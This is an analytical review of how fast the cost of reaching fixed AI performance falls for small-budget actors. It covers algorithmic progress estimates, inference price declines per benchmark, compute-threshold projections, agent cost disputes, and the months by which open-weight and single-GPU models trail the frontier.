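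Forethought also compares two measures of progress from 2017 to 2025. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold for frontier developers, whose compute grew every year, and 155-fold for a small actor who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. It therefore doubled about every 7 months at the frontier and every 13 months for the small actor. Forethought seems to have used an earlier version of the paper, in which the Transformer's advantage at 2017 compute was 91-fold instead of 77-fold, so both totals are probably somewhat high.

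### Reworking the gap with slower progress for small actors

A 155-fold gain over eight years is about 1.9-fold a year. If the small actor's algorithms improve at that rate and the leader's still improve 2.8-fold, the small actor's effective compute grows 2.7-fold a year instead of 3.9-fold. The value of *a* falls from 1.37 to 0.98, and the same formula gives a peak at:

t = ln(2.64 ÷ 0.98) ÷ (0.155 × 1.66) ≈ 3.9 years

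The gap peaks only about six months later, but at 0.30 instead of 0.20. After ten years it is 0.17, compared with the original model's 0.09, and it takes about 15 years to shrink to that level. The small actor still catches up eventually on this measure. Fogelson and colleagues make the same point more generally, showing that an algorithm that works better at scale has the same effect in the equations as faster growth in the leader's spending.

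By year ten, the small actor's remaining error accounts for nearly all of the gap, so the gap depends much more on the small actor's rate of progress than on the leader's. Raising the leader's algorithmic growth to 3.5-fold a year, the rate implied by the 21,400-fold figure, increases the ten-year gap only from 0.17 to 0.18.

The figure of 1.9 is probably too low for most of the budgets in this reference. At the March 2026 contract price for an H100, 10^18 FLOP costs less than $2, and $1,000 buys 600 times as much compute. The 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in the table above would cost about $22,000. An actor with $100,000 can therefore already get all the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues calculated for 2023, but not any that appear only at the much larger scales of 2026.

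However, nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, which small actors adopted years ago, so they cannot get that gain again. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a commentary that draws on the same research, estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to perhaps a tenfold gain. Spread over eight years, that is only 1.3-fold a year.

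Karpathy's results suggest that progress at small scales can still be fast. His training time for GPT-2 fell 14.5-fold, or at least threefold a year. Part of that gain came from better training data, whose effect Gundlach and colleagues did not test, and part came from using the chips more efficiently, which saves time and money without reducing the number of FLOP. An actor who pays for chips by the hour benefits as much from those savings as from needing fewer FLOP.

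### The case for much faster catch-up

Other estimates put the rate far above 2.8-fold a year. The most direct method tracks successive models that reached the same level of performance with less compute, and measures how quickly the requirement fell. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the median across performance levels is about 16-fold a year, and an average that gives more weight to the levels with the most data is almost 60-fold. These figures describe catch-up, meaning how quickly others can match an existing model with less compute.

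Forecasts of access depend heavily on the rate chosen. The table shows how long the cost of training a $10 million model would take to fall within the two smaller budgets if hardware improves 1.4-fold a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Years until it costs $100,000 | Years until it costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (hardware only) | 13.7 | 27 |
| 1.9-fold | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| 2.8-fold | 3.4 | 6.7 |
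| 10-fold | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 16-fold | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The rise in rental prices during 2026 looks small compared with algorithmic progress, which would offset the 38% increase in one-year H100 contract prices in about four months at 2.8-fold a year, or six months at 1.9-fold. So renting an older chip can get more expensive while reaching a given level of performance gets cheaper.

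The highest estimates are the least reliable. A review in Epoch AI's newsletter notes that many of these trend lines are based on only a few models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from these two models would imply that training efficiency improves fivefold every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year. It is more likely that xAI used more compute than it needed. Developers may also tune newer models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

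Statistical models of many AI systems at once give lower but still uncertain rates. The 22,000-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues assumes that all laboratories are equally skilled at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the growth rate in either direction, and that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. After allowing for these uncertainties, the newsletter's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

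Even 10-fold a year is hard to explain by better algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies about a million-fold gain, and their designs are not different enough to account for it. The review attributes much of the rest to better data, including text written by stronger models. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model, can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

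Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the estimates measure and which models they include. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models trained from scratch predict ordinary text. The catch-up estimates use benchmark scores and include models that learned from better ones. An actor who can use a stronger model's answers, as the developers of s1-32B did, may well progress at something like the faster rates, while one who has to start from raw text should expect the slower ones.

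The faster rates cannot simply go into the equation for the gap, because imitation is unlikely to take anyone far beyond the model they are imitating. At 16-fold a year, plus hardware gains, the small actor's effective compute would grow 22-fold annually against 14-fold for the leader, and the small actor would eventually overtake. For actors who rely on imitation, the number of months they are behind is a better measure.

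### A billion-dollar workload in ten years

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors are mostly at Google DeepMind, applies this kind of reasoning to running AI systems instead of training them. It assumes that hardware improves about 1.5-fold a year and that algorithms for running models improve about 3-fold. Together these would cut the cost of a fixed workload 4.5-fold a year, which the paper rounds down to 4. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $244,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. An actor with $10 million could afford it in a little over three years, and one with $100,000 in six to seven.

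They list recent achievements, such as the AI-generated solution to the forced Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and imagine that almost anyone could launch such a project for a few dollars. If costs fell 4-fold a year for ten years, a project that costs a few million dollars today would cost a few dollars.

The arithmetic is correct, but most of the million-fold reduction comes from algorithms, which contribute a factor of about 18,000, while hardware contributes a factor of 58. The table compares the projection with results under some less favourable assumptions.

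| Assumption | Cost after 6 years | Cost after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year throughout | $244,000 | $950 |
| 4-fold for five years, then hardware alone at 1.5-fold | $651,000 | $129,000 |
| Hardware alone at 1.5-fold | $88 million | $17 million |
| Hardware alone, for a job limited by memory speed (8% a year) | $630 million | $463 million |

The last row uses the growth rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for the memory bandwidth per dollar of Nvidia's chips. This case is pessimistic because developers keep finding ways to reduce the data a model has to read, but it shows how much a projection based on peak speed can overstate hardware's contribution.

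The 3-fold rate for algorithms is conservative compared with recent declines in the price of running models. Genewein and colleagues cite measurements of 5-fold to 13-fold a year, though competition between providers explains part of these declines. None of these series covers a full decade, so the projection extends the trend well beyond the evidence. Extending the 13-fold rate for ten years would implausibly reduce the cost of the billion-dollar workload to less than a cent.

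Genewein and colleagues say that even if their estimate is wrong by some orders of magnitude, or the trends last only five years, today's AI abilities would still become a cheap commodity to some degree. The second row of the table supports this for organisations. Many companies and university groups could afford the workload at $129,000, but most individuals could not.

A fixed workload also becomes less valuable as frontier systems improve. Genewein and colleagues note that more advanced systems may need much more compute, and that attackers and defenders in computer security may both use far more compute as it gets cheaper. If a small actor can run today's best system for $1,000 in 2036, that system might no longer work against defences built with newer ones.

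### How many models will cross a fixed threshold

Regulators who use a fixed training-compute threshold to decide which models to oversee need to know how many models will exceed it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It estimates the compute of each year's largest training run from investment, hardware price-performance and the length of the run. It then assumes the year's other models are distributed below that maximum in roughly the same pattern as in the past, and counts those above the threshold.

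| Scenario | Hardware for the largest training run in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

These figures mostly describe large developers. At the March 2026 contract price, 10^26 FLOP costs about $165 million. If only hardware improved, at 1.4-fold a year, that cost would take more than eight years to fall to $10 million. In the median scenario, spending on the largest run grows about threefold a year while price-performance grows only 1.3-fold, so most of the growth in the run's compute comes from higher spending.

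The projection also leaves out many of the models that small actors make. Epoch AI counts only notable models, such as those that set a record or attract many citations. When it made the projection, at least 324 models had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them qualified as notable. Epoch AI also counts a base model and its later versions as one entry, as with DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1, so someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model adds nothing to the total.

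Epoch AI did not include algorithmic progress because the estimates were too uncertain, but even the slower rates would make a large difference over five years. If algorithms improved 2.8-fold a year, a developer in 2030 could match a 10^26 FLOP model from 2025 with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost around $1 million at the March 2026 price. At 1.9-fold a year, it would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP and $6.7 million. An actor with $10 million could pay for either run, and both would be far below the 10^26 threshold.

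## What it costs to run a model at a fixed level of performance

Few small actors need to train a model, because companies sell access to existing ones. Customers pay per token, and the price already reflects chip costs, utilisation and software efficiency, so an analyst does not have to estimate them separately. The price can also be far below the cost of running the same model alone, because each time a chip reads the model's parameters from memory, a provider can use them for many customers and split the cost among them. For most small actors, the price of hosted inference is therefore a better measure of access than the price of a chip.

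Prices per token can mislead, since models differ in ability and in how many tokens they need. Researchers get around the difference in ability by fixing a benchmark score and finding the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* quotes a well-known example from Stanford's AI Index. A million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. To allow for the number of tokens as well, researchers calculate the cost of answering a question:

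cost per question = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Output tokens include the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which can be much longer than the answer itself.

### A 5- to 10-fold fall each year

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, used this method on prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They took the lowest token prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and combined them with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. Their largest sample has 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted this equation, with *t* in years:

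ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + β₂ × t

The price is the cost of running the whole benchmark. The middle term holds the score constant and stretches the score scale near 0% and 100%, where a model has to improve more to gain each point. The price of reaching a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year.

The main results below leave out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and the mathematics problems come from a mock version of AIME.

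| Benchmark | Annual fall in price | 90% interval | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | – |

The software result is too uncertain to be much use, since its interval includes a price rise. Prices fell 31-fold a year at the highest GPQA scores but only 1.7-fold at the lowest, so someone who needs only a weak model has little reason to expect its price to keep falling quickly.

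### How little of the fall comes from hardware

Gundlach and colleagues treat the decline as the product of three factors: cheaper hardware, stronger competition and better algorithms. They take the hardware factor from an Epoch AI estimate of chip price-performance. To measure competition, they use open-weight models as a baseline. Any company can host an open-weight model, so they expect its price to stay close to the cost of the chips, while the owner of a closed model can charge more until rivals appear. They therefore divide the overall decline by the open-weight decline to get the effect of shrinking profit margins. They then divide the hardware factor out of the open-weight decline and attribute the rest to better algorithms.

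| Annual factor | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware accounts for 21% of the decline in the cost of running a model at a fixed score on GPQA, the science test, and 15% of the decline on the mathematics test. At that rate, cheaper hardware alone would take almost five years to reduce the GPQA cost by as much as it fell in one year.

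The competition factor is especially uncertain, because the intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap, almost completely on GPQA Diamond and partly on the mathematics test. The "algorithms" factor is whatever remains after the other factors are accounted for, so it includes better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs, along with any fall in the margins of companies that host open-weight models. To support their figure, Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from better models between 2023 and 2025, but that is about 1.8-fold a year.

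The hardware share could be too low, because peak speed doesn't capture improvements in memory and in the links between chips. According to the Epoch AI figures given earlier, the world's capacity for agentic inference grew about 1.8 times as much as its 8-bit computing capacity over the past year. If price-performance for inference had outpaced peak speed by the same ratio, the hardware factor would be 2.5 and would explain just over half of the GPQA decline. This estimate is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because the Epoch figures measure total capacity rather than price, and GPQA does not involve long agentic tasks.

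### Why estimates range from 1.7-fold to 900-fold

Epoch AI's latest estimate is somewhat higher than Gundlach and colleagues' range. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of a given score fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, based on data starting in 2023. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games.

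Their main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025 the cheapest way to reach it was a new OpenAI reasoning model, at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. An actor with $1,000 could have bought about 3,300 answers at the earlier price and 2.5 million at the later one. (Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing faster than the rate of Moore's Law* gives the threshold as 81.25%, which is the score of a model that knows 75% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options.)

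This 725-fold drop is much faster than the average of 13-fold a year, which would have lowered the price only to about 0.6 cents. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a new level of performance at first falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold after two years. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for an ability nobody else sells.

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Cottier (2025) repeated this range in a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. The Epoch AI study measured the price per token, so it missed the extra tokens that reasoning models use. It started in April 2023, when the market was very new, and Gundlach and colleagues had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Epoch AI later called the study less than ideal evidence, partly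 because it was unusually exposed to models that had trained on the test questions or similar ones.

Estimates of how fast inference costs fall can depend as much on the statistical method as on the data. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* fitted the same scores from one coding benchmark in several ways. An ordinary regression gave a halving time of 2.4 months, or a 31-fold fall in cost per year, and an inverse regression gave one month, or a fall of about 3,000-fold per year.

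*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the slowest estimate, and it covers the whole market instead of just the cheapest models. Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one measure of capability and used it to adjust the list prices of hundreds of models. From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price per token fell about 40%, or 1.7-fold, a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). The lowest price above a fixed level of capability fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level.

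A customer who stayed with the same model would have saved only about 7% a year. Nearly all the improvement came when companies released better models at similar prices, and half of it came in two months of 2025. Small actors therefore have to keep switching models to benefit from the trend.

Zhu's figures do not refute the 13-fold estimate, because they are prices per token rather than per completed question. Zhu also tried to estimate the price per task, but the results were consistent with either a rise or a fall. The token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's series.

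Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, while rents for older chips were rising. Zhu does not test whether the two are connected, and a few months without an important cheap model release could also explain the result. By August, according to PYMNTS, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all recently cut or frozen their token prices.

For someone free to choose the cheapest model for each job, a reasonable estimate is that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls 5-fold to 13-fold a year. This estimate is much less certain for long software tasks than for test questions, because there is so little data on software tasks.

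### The rising cost of the best results

The cost of getting the best available score rose even as the price of any given score fell. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on their benchmarks grew 3- to 18-fold a year, though this estimate rests on only a handful of record-holders per benchmark. The newer models were often larger and reasoned for longer. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

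The average cost of a benchmark run across all models also did not fall. It rose for GPQA Diamond and stayed roughly level for SWE-bench Verified, where a full run of some models cost thousands of dollars.

A small actor with a fixed budget per question benefits less from AI progress than one would expect from the headline scores. On GPQA Diamond, holding the cost constant cuts the measured rate of improvement by about half. On the mathematics test it cuts the rate by only about 15%, and a model costing 10 cents to run on the whole test matched one costing a dollar about three months later.

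### The dispute over the cost of agents

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that agents may be getting more expensive even relative to the work they do. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task that an agent can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a human expert would need. This "time horizon" has grown exponentially, and Ord asks how much of that growth came from spending more on each task.

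Ord uses a METR chart that plots the time horizon of several models against the money spent per task. Each curve rises steeply, then flattens as extra spending stops helping. Ord divides the cost of a task by the time a human would need to do it, and compares the resulting hourly rate with about $120 for a software engineer. At their most economical point, the models cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for o3.

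The rates were much higher near the models' limits. Grok 4's rate rose to $13 an hour and o3's to $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour ones, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord concludes that METR's trend partly reflects unsustainable spending, and that practical use will increasingly lag behind it.

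Ord calls this moderate evidence. The chart covers only a few models, and METR estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from an earlier model's prices, so those models' true costs may be several times lower.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that larger tasks also cost more when people do them. If an agent uses twice as many tokens on a task that is twice as long, its cost remains the same share of the human cost, and this kind of progress can continue without pricing agents out of the market. Only a rising share would be a warning sign. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came at a constant, low share, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, the charts illustrate the idea with invented data and do not test it.

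Ord's hourly rate already makes this adjustment, since dividing it by $120 gives the share of human cost. The disagreement is therefore about whether that share is rising. On his figures, it ranges from 0.3% for Grok 4 at its cheapest to almost 300% for o3 at its limit. Gundlach and colleagues' results give Ord some support. The cost of a record score rose while the questions on their benchmarks stayed the same, so longer tasks cannot explain the increase. However, the new records did require models to solve some of the harder questions.

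Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that new abilities can be expensive, but that the expense is likely to be temporary. Ord considered only models that were among the best available when they came out, so his comparison does not show how quickly a given ability gets cheaper afterwards. For example, in April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell roughly threefold.

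Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance generally falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. It warns that the decline could slow, since there is probably a size below which models cannot be good general agents. Small models that imitate larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

### A fixed task and the hardest feasible task

Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, because the cost of a given task can fall while the cost of the hardest task AI can do keeps rising. A two-hour software task at the limit of GPT-5's ability costs about $240 per attempt on Ord's figures. The table shows how both costs would change if, each year, the cost of this task falls to a fifth and the cost of the hardest task AI can do triples. Both rates are at the low end of the estimates above.

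| Years later | Cost of the original task | Attempts for $1,000 | Cost of the hardest feasible task | Attempts for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $240 | 4 | $240 | 4 |
| 1 | $48 | 20 | $720 | 1 |
| 2 | $9.60 | 104 | $2,160 | 0 |
| 3 | $1.92 | 520 | $6,480 | 0 |

After three years, an actor with $1,000 could attempt the original task hundreds of times but could not afford one attempt at the hardest task. An actor with $100,000 could attempt the hardest task 15 times. If the cost of the hardest task grew 18-fold a year instead, one attempt would cost $1.4 million, and $10 million would pay for seven.

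The actor with $1,000 can wait for the price to fall. If a new ability costs *C* per task, the actor can spend *B*, and the price falls by a factor of *f* each year, the wait in years is:

wait = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(f)

Someone willing to pay $240 per task would wait about 8 months for the hardest task of year one, 16 months for year two's and 25 months for year three's. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the waits would be about 5, 10 and 15 months. So Ord's growing delay can occur even if prices fall as fast as Epoch AI estimates, as long as the cost of the hardest tasks keeps rising. But these rates of decline come mostly from test questions and might not apply to long software projects.

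### When the price list misleads

Once most models do well on a benchmark, a falling price shows only that passing an old test has become cheaper. Foà, Premoli and Bertolotti tracked 209 models up to April 2026 and found that the best were approaching the maximum score on GPQA. Developers can also tune models to popular tests, and Zhu found signs consistent with such contamination in six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Even a correct ranking of models is a weak basis for estimating how fast prices fall. Removing those six benchmarks left the ranking almost unchanged, but under one standard correction for measurement error it reduced the estimated annual fall in price from 53% to 30%.

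Costs measured on test questions also leave out much of the cost of real work. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article points out that a business also pays for failed attempts, for software to check the results and for a person to approve them. These costs probably fall much more slowly than the price of tokens.

Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the decline comes from AI companies selling at a loss. A subsidised price is what customers actually pay, but it could rise when investors stop funding the losses. If providers were charging half their costs, ending the subsidy would double prices, which a 5-fold annual decline would offset in about five months. Subsidies could therefore badly distort a short price series but have little effect on the outlook for the next decade.

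A provider's listed prices also apply only to customers it accepts. The provider can monitor their requests, and developers do not sell some of their strongest models to the public. A cheap model may be useless to a criminal gang if using it leaves a record. Open-weight models reduce this problem because many companies can host them. As of November 2025, most of the best-value models on GPQA Diamond at low and medium prices were open-weight, while closed models had the highest scores.

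Someone who downloads a model avoids the provider's controls but still has to pay to run it. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that open-weight models would matter somewhat less if AI systems came to need much more computation per use. An actor whom every provider refuses would have to pay for that computation on its own or rented chips, so hardware prices would affect it directly.

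## How soon frontier performance runs on consumer hardware

People who run open-weight models on their own machines usually have to use weaker models than the leading laboratories sell. Researchers measure this gap as a capability lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a level of performance and a cheaper or open-weight model matching it. For example, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 reached several of the same benchmark scores on 20 January 2025, so the lag at those scores was 4.3 months.

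Measuring the lag between frontier models and accessible ones avoids most of the assumptions needed to convert a budget into compute and compute into performance. But the result depends on which models count as accessible. DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so researchers measure one lag for open-weight models of any size and another for models that fit on a particular machine.

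### How much memory a model needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its parameters fit in memory that the chip can read quickly. The amount needed is:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Developers often publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take up two bytes each. Users can round them to 4 bits, which loses some quality. Epoch AI uses an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter for 4-bit models. Working memory includes a cache of what the model has already computed about the text so far, and this cache grows with the length of the text. For 8,000 tokens, Epoch AI assumes about 7.1 gigabytes of cache and another 2.1 for software. A model with 32 billion parameters, the size of s1-32B, therefore needs:

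32 billion × 0.54 bytes + 9.2 GB ≈ 26.5 GB

This fits on an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, which has 32 gigabytes of memory, but not on its predecessor, the RTX 4090, which has 24. On the same assumptions, the largest model that fits has about 27 billion parameters on the 4090 and 40 billion on the 5090.

The largest open-weight models need many such cards. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters. The table shows how many RTX 5090s would hold the parameters of three large models at 4 bits, and what the cards would cost at $6,599 each. That was the lowest price at the retailer Newegg in mid-November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*.

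| Model | Parameters | Memory for parameters | RTX 5090s | Cost of cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 32-billion-parameter model | 32 billion | 17 GB | 1 | $6,600 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 753 billion | 407 GB | 13 | $86,000 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 1 trillion | 540 GB | 17 | $112,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | 918 GB | 29 | $191,000 |

These costs leave out the computers around the cards, and the large models would need at least one more card for working memory. An actor with $100,000 could not buy enough cards for Kimi K2 but could rent enough chips to run it. Eight H100s have a total of 640 gigabytes of memory and rent for about $28 an hour at the median advertised rate of October 2026, so $1,000 pays for 35 hours with a trillion-parameter model.

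Memory also limits speed, because the chip has to read every active parameter to produce each token. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 40 gigabytes at 4-bit precision. A MacBook Pro that reads 546 gigabytes a second could produce at most 14 tokens a second with this model, and in practice it produces 8 to 12. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B is larger, but only 5.1 billion of its parameters are active for each token, so the same laptop produces 40 to 60 tokens a second. Mixture-of-experts designs like this one make a model faster without reducing the memory it takes up.

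People can exceed these limits by keeping part of a model in the computer's ordinary memory, which is much slower, or by rounding its parameters to about 2 bits, which reduces quality further. Performance also depends on software. In tests for *Silicon Showdown* (2026), the older RTX 4090 began its answers more than 2.2 times as fast as the RTX 5090, possibly because developers had not yet tuned their software for the newer card. *Silicon Showdown* also found a delay between the release of a new open model and support for it in the fastest software. A lag based on release dates does not include this delay.

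Some consumer machines have far more memory than a gaming card. According to *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), memory on consumer accelerators grew from 10–20 gigabytes in 2020 to 128–512 in 2025, thanks to designs such as Apple's, where the processor and graphics chip share memory. Even 512 gigabytes would not quite hold Kimi K2 at 4 bits.

### One gaming card in August 2025

In an August 2025 study, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on a single gaming card with the best models of any kind. The size limit was 28 billion parameters at first and 40 billion once the RTX 5090 went on sale. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time and measured the average gap between the lines in months.

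| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of benchmarks, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between pairs of answers | 12.4 months |

Anyone could therefore run a model about as good as the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier on a card that sold for under $2,500 at the time. The first three results are not independent, because the index includes the other two benchmarks. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. The LM Arena result fits this explanation, since users choose their own questions. The small models were also catching up on LM Arena, gaining about 125 points a year compared with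 80 for the frontier.

Some of the assumptions favour the small models. The working-memory figure is for 8,000 tokens, but some reasoning models generate an average of 20,000, which would increase the cache to about 16 gigabytes. The 32-billion-parameter model would then need about 35 gigabytes and no longer fit on the card, unless the user had software that shrinks the cache. Most of the scores come from Artificial Analysis, which tests full-precision versions. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* estimates that a 4-bit copy typically scores one to three points lower on its index.

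### Small models in 2026

Small models kept up with the frontier over the following year. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters matched frontier reasoning models from less than a year before. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index with extended reasoning and 37 without it. The higher score matched GPT-5's at its medium setting, according to HyperAI's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*. OpenAI had released GPT-5 eight months earlier.

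Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B in August. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this score put it level with GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheap hosted model in Roodman and Bye's example, and one point behind GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are at least 28 times its size. In a June comparison in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from March. A model that fits on one gaming card was therefore about five months behind on this index.

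Progress was faster than at least one expert expected. In a talk covered by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman forecast that a model performing like GLM-5.2 would fit on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, and called that estimate conservative. Qwen 3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 on the index more than a year before that date.

One index score is weak evidence that the two models are equally useful, though. Artificial Analysis has since revised its index, and its page *Qwen3.8 27B* now lists a score of 20. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so the drop does not mean that the model got worse. The page also describes the model as slow and expensive for its size, averaging 28.8 minutes and $3.53 per task. Part of its performance comes from generating a lot of text, which is a bigger drawback on a single home graphics card than in a data centre.

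*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* claims that the intelligence available on a top MacBook Pro doubled every 10.7 months, based on the best model that fitted on the laptop going from a score of 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. Changes to the index also undermine this claim, since harder questions would produce a different doubling time. Nor does a score of 20 on such an index mean twice the ability of a score of 10. The comparison is more useful for showing what caused the improvement. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes and its speed rose by only about half, so nearly all the improvement came from better models and better ways of compressing them.

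A small model may already be good enough for everyday questions. *Intelligence per Watt* compared local models with Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, on real chat requests. The best local model's answers were at least as good 28% of the time in April 2024 and 78% in August 2025.

### The price of running a model at home

The RTX 5090 has become much more expensive because of the same shortage that raised the price of Nvidia's workstation cards. It launched at $1,999 and sold for $2,250 in September 2025, but a year later the cheapest one in the US cost $4,999, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. The price was $6,599 in mid-November. TechRadar's *The Nvidia RTX 5090 Founder's Edition costs $8,000* found Nvidia's own version at $8,000 in the Cyber Monday sales, when a complete computer containing one cost $7,999. Prices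 may have peaked, since Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) reported on 30 November that the cheapest cards in Germany had dropped to about €7,200, after some had reached nearly €9,000 in the previous two weeks.

An actor with $100,000 could buy twelve of those $7,999 computers. For the price of one, the actor could instead rent an H100, which has two and a half times as much memory, for 94 days at October's advertised rate. As with data-centre chips, buying saves money only with heavy use, though someone who wants to keep their activity private may be willing to pay more.

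An actor with $1,000 would have to choose a card with less memory, such as the 16-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti, which cost $761 in September 2026. By Epoch AI's arithmetic, it can hold a model of about 12 billion parameters, or somewhat more, since smaller models usually need less working memory. In Epoch AI's data, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in May 2025, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini eight months earlier. The DeepSeek model may be unusually good at benchmarks because DeepSeek trained it on a stronger model's answers. Even so, the lag behind the frontier is probably not much longer for a $761 card than for one that costs nine times as much, at least on test questions.

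### Open-weight models of any size

Actors who can rent a server can run larger models, so the relevant lag for them is between frontier models and the best open-weight model of any size.

| Published | Researchers | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
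| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

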